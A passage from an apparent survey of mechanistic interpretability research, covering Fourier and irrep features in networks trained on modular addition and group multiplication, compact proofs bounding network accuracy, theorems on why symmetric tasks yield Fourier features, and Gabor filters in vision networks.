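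Finding the strongest Fourier component would not distinguish a cosine from a square wave, because a square wave's strongest component is a cosine of the same period. Its other components are weaker waves at odd multiples of that frequency, with 1/3 of the main wave's height at three times the frequency, 1/5 at five times, and so on. In the widest networks, the wave at three times the frequency reached 0.22 of the main wave's height and the wave at five times reached 0.07, while most other components were at 0.04 to 0.06. An ideal square wave would have 0.33 and 0.20, so the trained weights are somewhere between a cosine and a square wave.

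Swaroop suggests that the shape of the waves depends on the activation function. In hand-built networks with random phases, square input waves were slightly more accurate than cosines with 256 ReLU neurons (98.5% against 97.9%). With 64 neurons that square their input, as in Gromov's solution, cosines were more accurate (95.6% against 80.2%). Of the five activation functions Swaroop trained with, only ReLU led to square waves. This would explain why the two accounts differ, but Swaroop tested only networks with one hidden layer and only one training method.

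Swaroop also trained networks on data with 30% of the labels wrong, and they reached only 0.40% accuracy on unseen pairs, which is worse than guessing. Swaroop then took only the frequency and three phases of each neuron and used them to build new networks with square waves as input weights and cosines as output weights. These networks averaged 95.8% accuracy. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1%, so the high accuracy does not come from the procedure alone.

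Swaroop repeated the rebuilding on networks trained with correct labels, stopping training as soon as they had memorised the training pairs. These networks scored 0% on unseen pairs, while the rebuilt versions averaged 85.2%. This agrees with Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's finding that a network's hidden features can be good enough to generalise before its output does.

The 95.8% is weaker evidence for square waves than it may seem. Networks rebuilt from the same noisy networks with cosine input weights reached 94.3%. When the original networks were cleanly trained, cosines did marginally better than square waves. The frequencies and phases evidently matter much more than the exact shape of the wave.

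The rebuilt network is also a poor description of the noisy one, since the rebuilt network answers nearly every question correctly and the noisy one almost none. The right waves are readable in the noisy network's weights, but they are far from a complete description of it, because something else, probably the memorised wrong labels, determines its output.

### Irreps, cosets and the corners of a tetrahedron

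For groups in which order matters, researchers disagreed about what the features are. The usual test case is S5, the group of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings, x and y, and has to output xy, the single reordering equivalent to doing y and then x. Each neuron adds a weight for x to a weight for y, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by an output weight for each possible answer z.

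Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks by irreps. They found that each neuron's weights are combinations of the entries of one irrep's matrices, and they proposed an algorithm with three steps:

1. The network represents x and y as matrices.
2. The ReLU neurons multiply the matrices, which gives the matrix of xy.
3. The score of z is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix of xyz⁻¹, where z⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes z. The trace is largest when z undone and then xy done changes nothing, which happens when z = xy.

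For modular addition the matrices are rotations. A rotation by θ has trace 2cos θ, so the third step gives the clock score.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and described the neurons using cosets. For example, the 24 reorderings that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, and the 24 that send object 1 to position 2 form one of its cosets. A neuron's weights are nearly constant on such sets. Its two input weights add up to about zero when xy belongs to a particular set, such as all reorderings that send object 1 to position 2. For other inputs the neuron can be active, and it then raises the scores of all answers outside that set. With enough neurons, the right answer is the only one whose score every active neuron raises.

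Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both observations were correct and that both left out how the neurons work together. They found that the combinations of an irrep's entries used by the neurons come from a small set of vectors, which the irrep's matrices rearrange among themselves. For S4, the reorderings of four objects, the vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron, and every reordering acts as a rotation or reflection that moves corners onto corners. For A5, a group made up of 60 of the reorderings of five objects, they form an icosahedron. For S5, the main example, they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

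The tetrahedron is the easiest case to follow. There is one neuron for each ordered pair of corners (b, b′), and all the neurons share one direction in space. Given x and y, the neuron works as follows:

1. Undoing x moves b to some corner, and y moves b′ to some corner. The two input weights encode how high these corners lie along the shared direction.
2. The neuron's activity is the height of b's new corner minus the height of b′'s new corner, or zero if this is negative.
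3. The neuron adds a third of its activity to the score of each answer z, except that if z moves b′ onto b, it subtracts its whole activity instead.

The number 1/3 is minus the dot product of two different corners, and −1 is minus the dot product of a corner with itself. The right answer xy moves b′ onto b only if the two corners in step 1 are the same, and in that case the neuron's activity is zero, so the right answer never loses any score. If the four corners lie at heights 3, 1, −1 and −3, the neurons' activities add up to 20, the right answer scores 6.67, and the best wrong answers score 4.

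This account implies both earlier ones. The weights come from one irrep, and each corner is fixed by a subgroup of reorderings, so the weights are constant on that subgroup's cosets. Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that any weights satisfying both earlier descriptions must have the form they found.

Their account also explains why networks learn one of S5's two four-by-four irreps much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest set of vectors that the more common irrep rearranges has five members, so it needs 25 neurons, while the other's smallest set has ten, so it needs 100.

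Stander and colleagues changed parts of their networks and got results consistent with cosets. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to a network that the coset account could not describe and got results in the same direction, so the interventions did not decide between the accounts. Wu and colleagues relied instead on the finer structure in the weights and on proofs of accuracy, which the next section covers.

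Nobody has worked out the algorithm that about half of the 100 networks use. In many of these, the neurons do not share one direction, or some pairs of vectors have no neuron. Both earlier descriptions still fit all 100 networks.

### Multiplication modulo a composite number

All the accounts so far rely on undoing an operation. Multiplication modulo 15 cannot always be undone. For example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both give 12, so 12 could have come from multiplying either number by 3. The numbers modulo 15 therefore do not form a group under multiplication, and the scoring rule that uses z⁻¹ fails for every z that has no inverse.

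Chen, Hasan and colleagues, in *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (July 2026), propose that networks split the task into parts that are groups. Each part contains the numbers that have the same greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 15, the numbers whose greatest common divisor with 15 is 3 are 3, 6, 9 and 12. Multiplying any two of them gives a member of the set, and 6 acts as 1 does in ordinary multiplication. For example, 6 × 12 = 72, which leaves a remainder of 12. Multiplying repeatedly by 3 runs through 3, 9, 12, 6 and back to 3, so the set is a cycle of four, and Fourier waves over that cycle describe it. Each part has its own cycles and needs its own waves.

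In this account, the network first finds the class of the product, then scores the answers in that class using inverses defined within it. To score 12 as the answer to 4 × 3, it multiplies the product by the inverse of 12 within the class, which is 3. This gives 36, or 6 modulo 15. Because 6 is the identity in this class, as 1 is in ordinary multiplication, 12 gets the maximum score.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 165. Since 165 is 3 × 5 × 11, the numbers fall into eight classes. They reordered the numbers in each class by their cycles and took the Fourier transform of the embedding. For the 80 numbers that have inverses, 8 of 79 frequencies held 97% of the power, and the spectra for the other four classes they report were also sparse. One attention head's pattern changed at the boundaries between classes, while the other three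 heads' patterns varied within classes.

The fit to the network's scores is less convincing. Within each class, the waves explained between 71% and 99% of the variance. The 99% comes from a class with only two members, and the 71% from products of numbers that have inverses. Those products form an ordinary group, so the older account by irreps should already cover them, and the low figure suggests that something is missing there too. The fit also compares only answers within the right class, so it does not test how the network finds the class.

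Chen and colleagues call their evidence correlational because they have not yet removed or swapped any of these components to see whether the answers change. Their account also requires a modulus without repeated prime factors. Modulo 12, for example, 2 × 2 = 4, which shares a larger factor with 12 than 2 does, and multiplying further never gives 2 again. The class of 2 is therefore not a group. How a network represents such numbers is still an open question.

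## Proofs that measure how much a description accounts for

A formula can explain most of the variance in a network's scores and still be wrong, as the clock formula was for a pizza network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed the stricter test of using the description to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. If the description captures what the network does, the proof can be short and the bound can be close to the true accuracy.

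The simplest proof needs no description. A computer runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, but the computation it requires grows with the number of inputs. At the other extreme, guaranteeing that the accuracy is at least 0% requires no computation, but researchers call such a guarantee vacuous because it is empty.

A compact proof lies between these extremes and has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, a certain calculation on them never gives a number above the network's true accuracy. The second is the calculation itself, run on one trained network. The description determines which parts of the network the calculation follows in detail, and the calculation uses the worst values still possible for everything else. A wrong description can therefore make the guaranteed accuracy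 low, but the guarantee still holds.

Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and its tightness by the ratio of the guaranteed accuracy to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which sets out criteria for judging accounts of neural networks, treats length as a measure of simplicity and tightness as a measure of accuracy. It notes that the method can grade an account regardless of how researchers arrived at it.

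### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention head and no ReLU neurons. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

The model's answer comes almost entirely from the attention head. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and it copies what it attends to into the scores. For the input 50, 12, 30, 7, nearly all the attention goes to 50. For 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets 53% and the three 49s share the rest, so the right answer's score leads by much less.

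The first shortcut relies on attention being a weighted average. If the network is right on simpler inputs made from the same numbers, such as [50, 12, 12, 7] and [50, 30, 30, 7], it must also be right on [50, 12, 30, 7]. So the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. Because attention depends on a number's size, a proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as a single case and assume the worst among them. One pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next, so a proof can also keep that pattern and only bound the rest. Gross and colleagues combined such steps into 102 proof strategies. The table shows four of them, with guarantees averaged over the 151 networks.

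| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat the smaller numbers as one case | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also avoid multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |

The operation counts are rounded to powers of two. The last proof would save noticeably more work than the one above it only if the networks handled more than 64 numbers.

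Shorter proofs thus gave weaker guarantees, but the guarantee also depended on the quality of the description. Among proofs of the same length, it was higher for networks whose attention scores came closer to a single pattern. The clearest of these trends accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee between networks. Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers must be filled in by observation for each proof. Brute force requires about a billion, one score for each possible answer to each input. The second proof in the table requires about 16,000, and the shorter ones require 4,000 to 8,000.

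### The nonlinear layer as numerical integration

ReLU neurons are harder to summarise than attention. For modular addition, Nanda et al. and Zhong et al. had described the waves that enter the neurons and the waves that come out, but had checked the step in between only by running every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal et al. (2024) worked out how the neurons carry out this step in pizza networks with p = 59.

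In a pizza network, the midpoint of the two numbers lies in the direction w(a+b)/2, and the neurons have to double this angle to get the direction of the answer. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, θ, and gives its highest score to the answer in direction 2θ. Leaving out the midpoint's distance from the centre, such a neuron adds this amount to the score of answer c:

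ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 − θ)) · cos(wc − 2θ)

With infinitely many neurons spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons becomes an integral over θ, and the integral has an exact value:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 − θ)) · cos(wc − 2θ) dθ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the wave that peaks at the right answer. A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the area under the curve with rectangles, one for each neuron. Mathematicians call this numerical integration, or quadrature.

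For 9 + 5 on the clock face, for example, the midpoint lies towards 7 o'clock, at 210 degrees. Suppose there are eight neurons whose directions are 45 degrees apart. Four are inactive because their directions are more than 90 degrees from the midpoint's. The other four contribute as follows.

| Neuron's direction θ | Activity | Doubled direction 2θ | Added to 2 o'clock | Added to 3 o'clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
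| 135° | 0.26 | 270° | −0.22 | −0.26 |
| 180° | 0.87 | 0° | 0.43 | 0 |
| 225° | 0.97 | 90° | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 270° | 0.50 | 180° | −0.25 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Each rectangle is an eighth of a full turn wide, or 0.785 radians, so the areas are 0.62 for 2 o'clock and 0.56 for 3 o'clock. The exact integrals are 0.67 and 0.58. Eight rectangles are enough to put the right answer first. The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t is the same kind of sum with only the four neurons at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

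The trained weights match this account closely. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied in most detail, the neurons for one frequency had directions spread roughly evenly around the circle. A line that sets the output angle to twice the input angle fitted these neurons with an R² above 0.99.

The account also leads to a short proof. The curve under the integral never has a slope steeper than 2, so the height of a rectangle is wrong by at most twice the distance from the neuron's direction. Adding up these maximum errors takes one pass over the neurons and gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. With a small allowance for angles that are not exactly doubled, the proven bound on the error was between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral, depending on the frequency. The actual error, which Yip and colleagues found by running every input, was only 3% to 5%. They attribute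 the difference to having no efficient way to calculate how much the overlaps and gaps between neighbouring rectangles cancel.

Yip and colleagues count any bound below 100% as informative, but this is a low standard, since a naive bound already gives 85%. The proof also limits the error in one layer's output, which doesn't guarantee right answers. They repeated the analysis on 151 networks and found 100 in which every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. They counted each frequency in these networks as a separate case. The actual errors were below 10% in 82% of cases, and the median certified bound for those cases was 40%.

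Their analysis also showed that the pizza description was incomplete. The pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the network's scores, but the clock formula explained 98%, even though attention in this network is constant and cannot multiply waves. The clock formula fits better because more than 80% of the neurons also carry a weaker second wave at twice the main frequency. This wave raises the score of the right answer when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, where the pizza formula gives no information. Zhong and colleagues had kept only one circle when they compared the formulas, which would have removed the second wave.

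### Rival accounts of group networks

Wu and colleagues used proofs to compare two accounts of networks that combine reorderings of five objects. One is the coset account. In the other, their own, an irrep rearranges a small set of vectors. For each account, a program builds an idealised network that follows the description exactly. For each of the 14,400 input pairs, the program then calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network and how much that lead could shrink in the trained one. If the lead is larger than the most it could shrink, the trained network must be right for that pair. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds.

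In the idealised network built from the vectors, symmetry makes the lead the same for every pair, so one run is enough to find it. Over 100 trained networks, this proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The mean guarantee was 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Among the 55 networks whose weights had the structure the account requires, the mean was 91.7%.

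The proof based on the coset account could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. The account specifies the sets on which a neuron's weights are constant but leaves their values mostly unspecified, so the proof has to allow for bad values. The trained network could then differ from the idealised one by more than the right answer's lead over the other answers.

The zeros for the vector account were useful because the failed attempts to prove accuracy showed Wu and colleagues that they did not understand some of the networks. The networks whose neurons did not share a direction also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had found a worse solution. Wu and colleagues suspect that the networks with missing neurons approximate the full sum by numerical integration, as the pizza networks do.

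### What a bound measures

A tight bound proves that the network answers a certain share of inputs correctly, but not that anyone understands how. Brute force gives the tightest bound without any description of how the network works. A tight bound is evidence for a description only if the proof is also short, and even then a different description might support an equally short proof. Gross and colleagues say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks, which they had already analysed by ordinary methods.

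A low bound is harder to interpret, because it may reflect either the description or the way the proof handles leftover errors. The proof in the table that guarantees 70.2% adds two quantities that depend on the same number. Finding the worst case of each separately could use a different value of that number for each, which can't happen in a real input. To reduce this mismatch, the proof first moves the average effect of the shared number from one quantity into the other. Without this step, the proof based on the same description guarantees only 34.9%. Wu and colleagues accept that the assumptions in their coset proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary, and regard a vacuous bound as only weak evidence against an account.

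### Why the proofs do not scale

Gross and colleagues identified noise without any known structure as the main obstacle. If a hundred errors of size 1 have unrelated signs, they typically add up to about 10, but without a proof that the signs are unrelated, the bound has to allow for 100. In their networks, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Simplifying each matrix separately left small errors, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial. They speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

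Someone also had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a method for generating a proof from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features learned from many layers at once. To bound the error after each layer, the method multiplies the previous error by the most that the layer can amplify a difference, then adds the new error that the dictionary makes there. If each layer could triple a difference, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 590 after ten layers. For a small language model that writes simple stories, the method gives a non-vacuous bound within a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model.

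Part of the new error occurs because several features feed the same neuron, and ReLU applied to a sum is not the sum of ReLU applied to each part. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total size of a neuron's inputs on average. A penalty during training raised this to 80%, but also increased reconstruction error by 20%. With a milder penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of the second layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty.

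Researchers often read a language model's features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove an upper bound on how far the autoencoder's output can stray from the real activations when synonyms replace words in a sentence. This is a narrower guarantee than accuracy. In GPT-2, the bound grew in later layers. The largest gap they found by searching for bad cases also grew, so the increase is not only due to loose proofs.

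When they retrained the autoencoder for the sixth layer to make the gap easier to certify, the certified gap shrank by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee only that two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features would survive the synonyms. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2, which changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases when a synonym replaced one word. Each certificate also covers only one layer, because the software cannot yet follow the whole set of altered sentences through the model.

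This difficulty appears even in networks far smaller than language models. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters trained on simple algorithmic tasks. According to 4o4 AI's summary of the release, the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

One response, suggested by Gross and colleagues, is to replace proofs of worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, proposes a target for networks with dozens to hundreds of parameters. A researcher should be able to estimate the network's loss without running it on sampled inputs, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. Hilton reports that even this can be surprisingly difficult for a task such as finding the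 position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

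## Theorems on why symmetric tasks lead to Fourier features

Some proofs use a network's task or design to derive the form its features must take, whereas the proofs in the previous section test a description of a network that is already trained.

### Networks that ignore shifts

In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) studied networks whose output stays the same when their input shifts. For example, the input could be a list of numbers arranged in a ring, such as the brightness of pixels around a circle. A shift moves every number one place around the ring. The neurons' weights are complex numbers, which have a size and an angle.

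The theorem has four assumptions:

- Shifting the input leaves the output unchanged.
- Shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the opposite way, which is true of any weighted sum.
- If two sets of weights have the same size and give the same output for every input, they differ only by a rotation. That is, each neuron's weights in one set equal its weights in the other multiplied by a single complex number of size 1.
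- No neuron has only zero weights.

For a ring of five numbers, the first two assumptions imply that moving all the weights one place along doesn't change the output. It doesn't change their size either, so by the third assumption the moved weights are the original weights multiplied by some number u of size 1. Each weight is therefore u times its neighbour. Five steps lead back to the start, so u⁵ = 1 and u is a rotation by a multiple of 72 degrees. If the rotation is 72 degrees and the first weight is 1, the real parts of the weights are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, which are the values of cos(2πn/5). The imaginary parts follow the matching sine.

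For a ring of d numbers, the rotation is 360k/d degrees, where k is a whole number that the proof does not determine. If the activation function squares the magnitude of the weighted sum, the neuron's output for a list of real numbers is the list's power at frequency k. Shifting the list changes the phase of each wave in it but not the power, so the output stays the same.

The same argument works for any finite group. If the order of multiplication matters in the group, each neuron has a matrix of weights for every group element g, and the theorem gives W(g) = A·ρ(g)†, where ρ is an irrep, † means the conjugate transpose, and A is a fixed matrix. If all the weights are also orthonormal (at right angles to each other and of equal length), every irrep appears exactly once, and the weights determine the group's multiplication table. Marchetti and colleagues trained small networks to give the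 same output for a signal and a transformed copy, without specifying which group the transformations came from. They recovered the correct tables for three groups with six or eight elements. The method still worked in most of 20 runs when they added noise with about half the standard deviation of the signal.

Ordinary networks have real weights, and the only real numbers of size 1 are 1 and −1, so the same argument would allow only weights that are constant or alternate in sign. A real network therefore needs at least two neurons to represent one complex wave, a case the theorem does not cover. Marchetti and colleagues also do not know whether the third assumption holds for attention. The theorem excludes waves confined to one part of an image, such as Gabor functions, and it does not apply directly to modular addition, where shifting one of the two numbers changes the answer.

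### The largest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) give a different explanation for networks that add in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. They consider networks like Gromov's, where each neuron has three lists of weights, u, v and w. Given the numbers a and b, a neuron adds (u(a) + v(b))²·w(c) to the score of answer c.

Many settings of a network's weights give the right answer on every input. Weight decay, or another penalty on large weights, favours settings that achieve a wide margin with small weights. The margin is the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the score of the right answer and the highest score of any wrong answer. By an earlier theorem, as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the networks that minimise the loss approach the largest margin possible for the size of their weights.

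Morwani and colleagues prove that with at least 4(p−1) neurons, or 448 for p = 113, every network with the largest margin has these properties:

- Each neuron's three lists of weights are cosines with the same frequency and height.
- The output phase is the sum of the two input phases, as in Gromov's handwritten solution.
- Every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

The proof first replaces the best wrong score with the average of all the wrong scores, and averages the gap over all inputs. This average gap is a sum of separate contributions, one from each neuron. A neuron's contribution is proportional to

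Σ û(j)·v̂(j)·ŵ(−j)

where û, v̂ and ŵ are the Fourier transforms of its weights and j runs over all frequencies except zero. Each term multiplies three strengths, so spreading the weights over several frequencies is wasteful. If u, v and w each have strength 1 at a single frequency, the product is 1. If they split equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 so that the total size stays the same. Each product is then 0.35, and the two add up to only 0.71. The product is largest when the phases match, which gives the phase rule.

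The last step is to combine such neurons into a network that gives all wrong answers the same score and has the same gap on every input. The average gap then equals the true margin, and every other network with the largest margin must share both properties. Scores that are equal everywhere except at the right answer have equal power at every frequency, so the network needs every frequency.

Morwani and colleagues also apply the method to sparse parity, where the network receives a list of 1s and −1s and must output the product of k of them. With neurons that raise their input to the power k, the margin is largest only when the weights are equal in size on the k relevant inputs and zero on the rest. If all of a group's irreps can be written with real numbers, each neuron uses a single irrep. Under a further condition, which holds for the reorderings of up to five objects, the network uses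 every irrep except the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every element.

The main weakness of the result is its measure of weight size. Morwani and colleagues add up the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up the squares. Networks trained with their measure came close to the predicted margin, and almost all the power of each neuron's input weights was at one frequency. In networks with ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay, about 90% of the power was at one frequency, so the prediction held only approximately. The theorem also describes the best possible network and does not prove that training reaches it.

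### How one frequency takes over a neuron

He and colleagues followed the weights during training in their study of modular addition. Before training, a neuron's random weights contain every frequency. For each one, let α be its strength in the input weights and β its strength in the output weights, and let D be twice the input phase minus the output phase. For neurons that square their input, trained on all pairs from small starting weights, they derive approximate rules for how fast the strengths change:

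- α changes at the rate 2p·α·β·cos D
- β changes at the rate p·α²·cos D

D also moves towards zero, which again gives the phase rule. Neither rate depends on any other frequency or neuron, so the frequencies grow independently.

The frequencies still end up with very unequal strengths, because a strong frequency grows faster than a weak one. Suppose two frequencies have matched phases from the start and strengths of 1 and 0.8, with α equal to √2·β for both. When the stronger one reaches 10, the weaker one is at 2.9, and when the stronger one reaches 100, the weaker one is only at 3.8. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates. They prove that if all frequencies start equally strong, the one with the best-matched phases dominates.

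The rules hold only while the weights are small and all answers get nearly equal scores. During that period, reducing the loss is approximately the same as increasing the average gap in Morwani and colleagues' proof, so the two explanations are consistent for the start of training. When He and colleagues trained a network on only 75% of the pairs, the losing frequencies remained after the network memorised its training pairs. Weight decay then removed them while accuracy on unseen pairs rose.

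Different neurons start with different random weights, so different frequencies become dominant in them. In He and colleagues' network with p = 23, the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies, and the phases within each frequency were spread almost evenly. In tests with a fixed number of neurons, networks with all frequencies and evenly spread phases separated the right answer from the wrong ones by the widest gap.

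### Composition in any finite group

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result from modular addition to every finite group. The networks receive two group elements and must output their product. The neurons again square their input, but they have separate weights for each position because the order of the elements may matter. Training uses the whole multiplication table and has two stages. The first changes only the direction of each neuron's weights, keeping their size fixed, and the second changes only the scale of each neuron's output.

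They prove that in the first stage, for random starting weights, every neuron converges with probability 1 to a single irrep and its complex conjugate. In the proof, each neuron's weights move uphill on a smooth landscape that measures how much the neuron helps the right answer. All stopping points except the single-irrep ones are either unstable, like the top of a mountain pass, or reachable only from a set of starting points with probability zero, so a random start avoids them.

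For irreps with matrices larger than one by one, the theorem adds that a neuron's Fourier coefficients for the irrep form a matrix of rank one, meaning a column of numbers times a row of numbers. For a four-by-four irrep, two lists of four numbers therefore determine all 16 coefficients. The neuron's weight for a group element is then the dot product of one fixed vector with another that the element has moved. Wu and colleagues found this form in the weights of trained networks, where the vectors were the corners of shapes such as a tetrahedron. The theorem does not explain why neurons would use those particular vectors.

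The convergence proof replaces the true loss with an approximation that is accurate when the scores are small. He and colleagues show that, for any fixed length of time, weights trained on the approximation stay close to those trained on the true loss if the scale of the scores is small enough. But the weights converge only in the limit of infinite time, so the theorem, though exact for the approximation, is only approximate for the true loss.

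### Deriving the waves from the training data

Wang, Yao and colleagues object to this approach in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026). They point out that He and colleagues' analysis of modular addition begins by splitting the weights into Fourier waves, which presupposes that waves are relevant to the task. Someone who did not already know the answer would have no reason to choose waves.

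Their alternative starts with statistics of the training data. For each first number x, they tabulate how often each second number y occurs with each answer z. When the weights are small, these tables largely determine how the weights change. Simpler statistics, such as how often each answer follows a given x, are uniform in modular addition and drop out of the equations.

When the data includes every pair and no wrong labels, the table for x is a shift by x places, divided by p. Shifts can be applied in any order with the same result, so they all share the same eigenvectors, which are lists that a shift only multiplies by a number. Each entry of an eigenvector is a fixed multiple of the one before it, so by the reasoning in Marchetti and colleagues' proof, the eigenvectors are the Fourier waves. When the equations are written in terms of these waves, they separate into one independent set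 for each frequency.

The objection is reasonable as a point about method, but it doesn't make the earlier theorem wrong. Any list of weights is a sum of Fourier waves, so He and colleagues assumed nothing false by writing it that way. The advantage of starting from the data is that a researcher could try it on a task whose solution nobody knows. Wang and colleagues give XOR as a second example and report finding the predicted frequency in trained networks. But shared eigenvectors exist only because the shifts can be applied in any order. If order matters in a group, its tables have no complete set of shared eigenvectors, so the method would need irreps or something similar.

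Wang and colleagues also add weight decay to the equations, so a neuron survives only if one of its frequencies grows fast enough to outpace the decay. In their experiments, 10% of the training labels were wrong. Without decay, the network memorised the training labels and got none of the unseen pairs right. With a moderate amount, it learned addition and did not fit the wrong labels, and with twice that amount it failed to train. At the moderate setting, most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew had most of their power at one frequency.

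### Which frequencies a network selects

None of these theorems predicts which five frequencies Nanda and colleagues' main network would use, and when p is prime, no theorem based on the task alone could. Multiplying every number by 3 modulo 113, for example, reorders the numbers but preserves addition, and it turns a wave of frequency k into one of frequency 3k. The right multiplier can turn any frequency into any other. So if the random starting weights favour no particular number, every frequency is equally likely to appear.

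That argument does not determine how many frequencies a network uses, and on this point the theorems conflict with what transformers learn. Networks with the largest margin use every frequency. For commutative groups, He and colleagues prove that each neuron is equally likely to learn any nontrivial irrep. With 512 such neurons and p = 113, the chance that all 56 frequencies appear is above 99%, yet Nanda and colleagues' transformers used between three and five. None of these theorems derives the smaller number. The mismatch probably arises because they describe neurons that learn independently, whereas a transformer's neurons all read the same trained embedding, which was subject to weight decay for thousands of epochs.

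The irreps of other groups have different sizes, so relabelling a group's elements cannot make all its irreps interchangeable. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists an open problem about which irreps a network learns. The problem is to find the probability that a network with one hidden layer learns each irrep of a given group, as a function of the network's width and the strength of weight decay. Levine suggests testing any answer against Chughtai and colleagues' published tables of the irreps their networks learned from different random starts.

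## Gabor functions in the first layer of vision networks

The waves that Marchetti and colleagues derived run across the whole input. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on photographs also learn waves in their first layer, but these fade out after a few pixels. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies every pixel it covers by the matching weight and adds up the results. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 96 first-layer filters of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so each has 363 weights. Alekseev and Bobe (2019) observe in *GaborNet* that CNNs trained on real images tend to learn mostly small striped patches in their first layer.

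Vision researchers already had some words for such patterns. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (Pérez, Alfarra et al., 2019) traces the list "blobs, edges, bars, curves and boundaries" to the work of Marr and Julesz. The Gabor function uses eight numbers to give details these words leave out, including the width of the stripes, how many there are and how quickly they fade.

### The formula and its parameters

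A Gabor function is a wave multiplied by a bell curve:

h(x, y) = A · exp(−x′²/2σ₁² − y′²/2σ₂²) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

Here x′ and y′ are the pixel's coordinates after moving the origin to the centre of the patch and turning the axes to line up with the stripes:

x′ = (x − x₀)·cos θ + (y − y₀)·sin θ

y′ = −(x − x₀)·sin θ + (y − y₀)·cos θ

| Parameter | What changing it does to the picture |
|---|---|
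| Position x₀, y₀ | Moves the whole patch |
| Orientation θ | Turns the patch |
| Wavelength λ | Makes the stripes wider or narrower (each is half a wavelength wide) |
| Phase φ | Slides the stripes sideways while the bell curve stays in place |
| Width σ₁ | Spreads the patch across the stripes, so that more or fewer are visible |
| Length σ₂ | Makes the stripes longer or shorter (σ₂/σ₁ is the elongation) |
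| Amplitude A | Raises or lowers the contrast |

A Gabor function with a wavelength of 8 pixels, a bell curve with σ₁ = 3 and a phase of 0 has a weight of 1 at the centre, 0 two pixels to either side, −0.41 at four pixels and 0.03 at eight. These weights form a light stripe between two dark ones, so the filter responds to a light bar about four pixels wide. If the phase is 90 degrees instead, the weight is 0 at the centre, 0.80 two pixels to one side and −0.80 two pixels to the other, so the filter responds to an edge between light and dark. "Bar" and "edge" therefore describe filters that differ only in phase, and neither word describes the filter with a phase of 45 degrees.

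### From signal theory to the visual cortex

The formula comes from *Theory of Communication* (1946), in which the physicist Dennis Gabor studied how precisely a signal can have both a time and a frequency. An endless wave has an exact frequency but no particular time, while a click has an exact time but contains every frequency. Gabor showed that the product of the two uncertainties cannot fall below a fixed value. The signals that reach this limit are waves multiplied by a bell curve. He treated each one as a unit of information, which, according to Information Philosopher, he called a logon.

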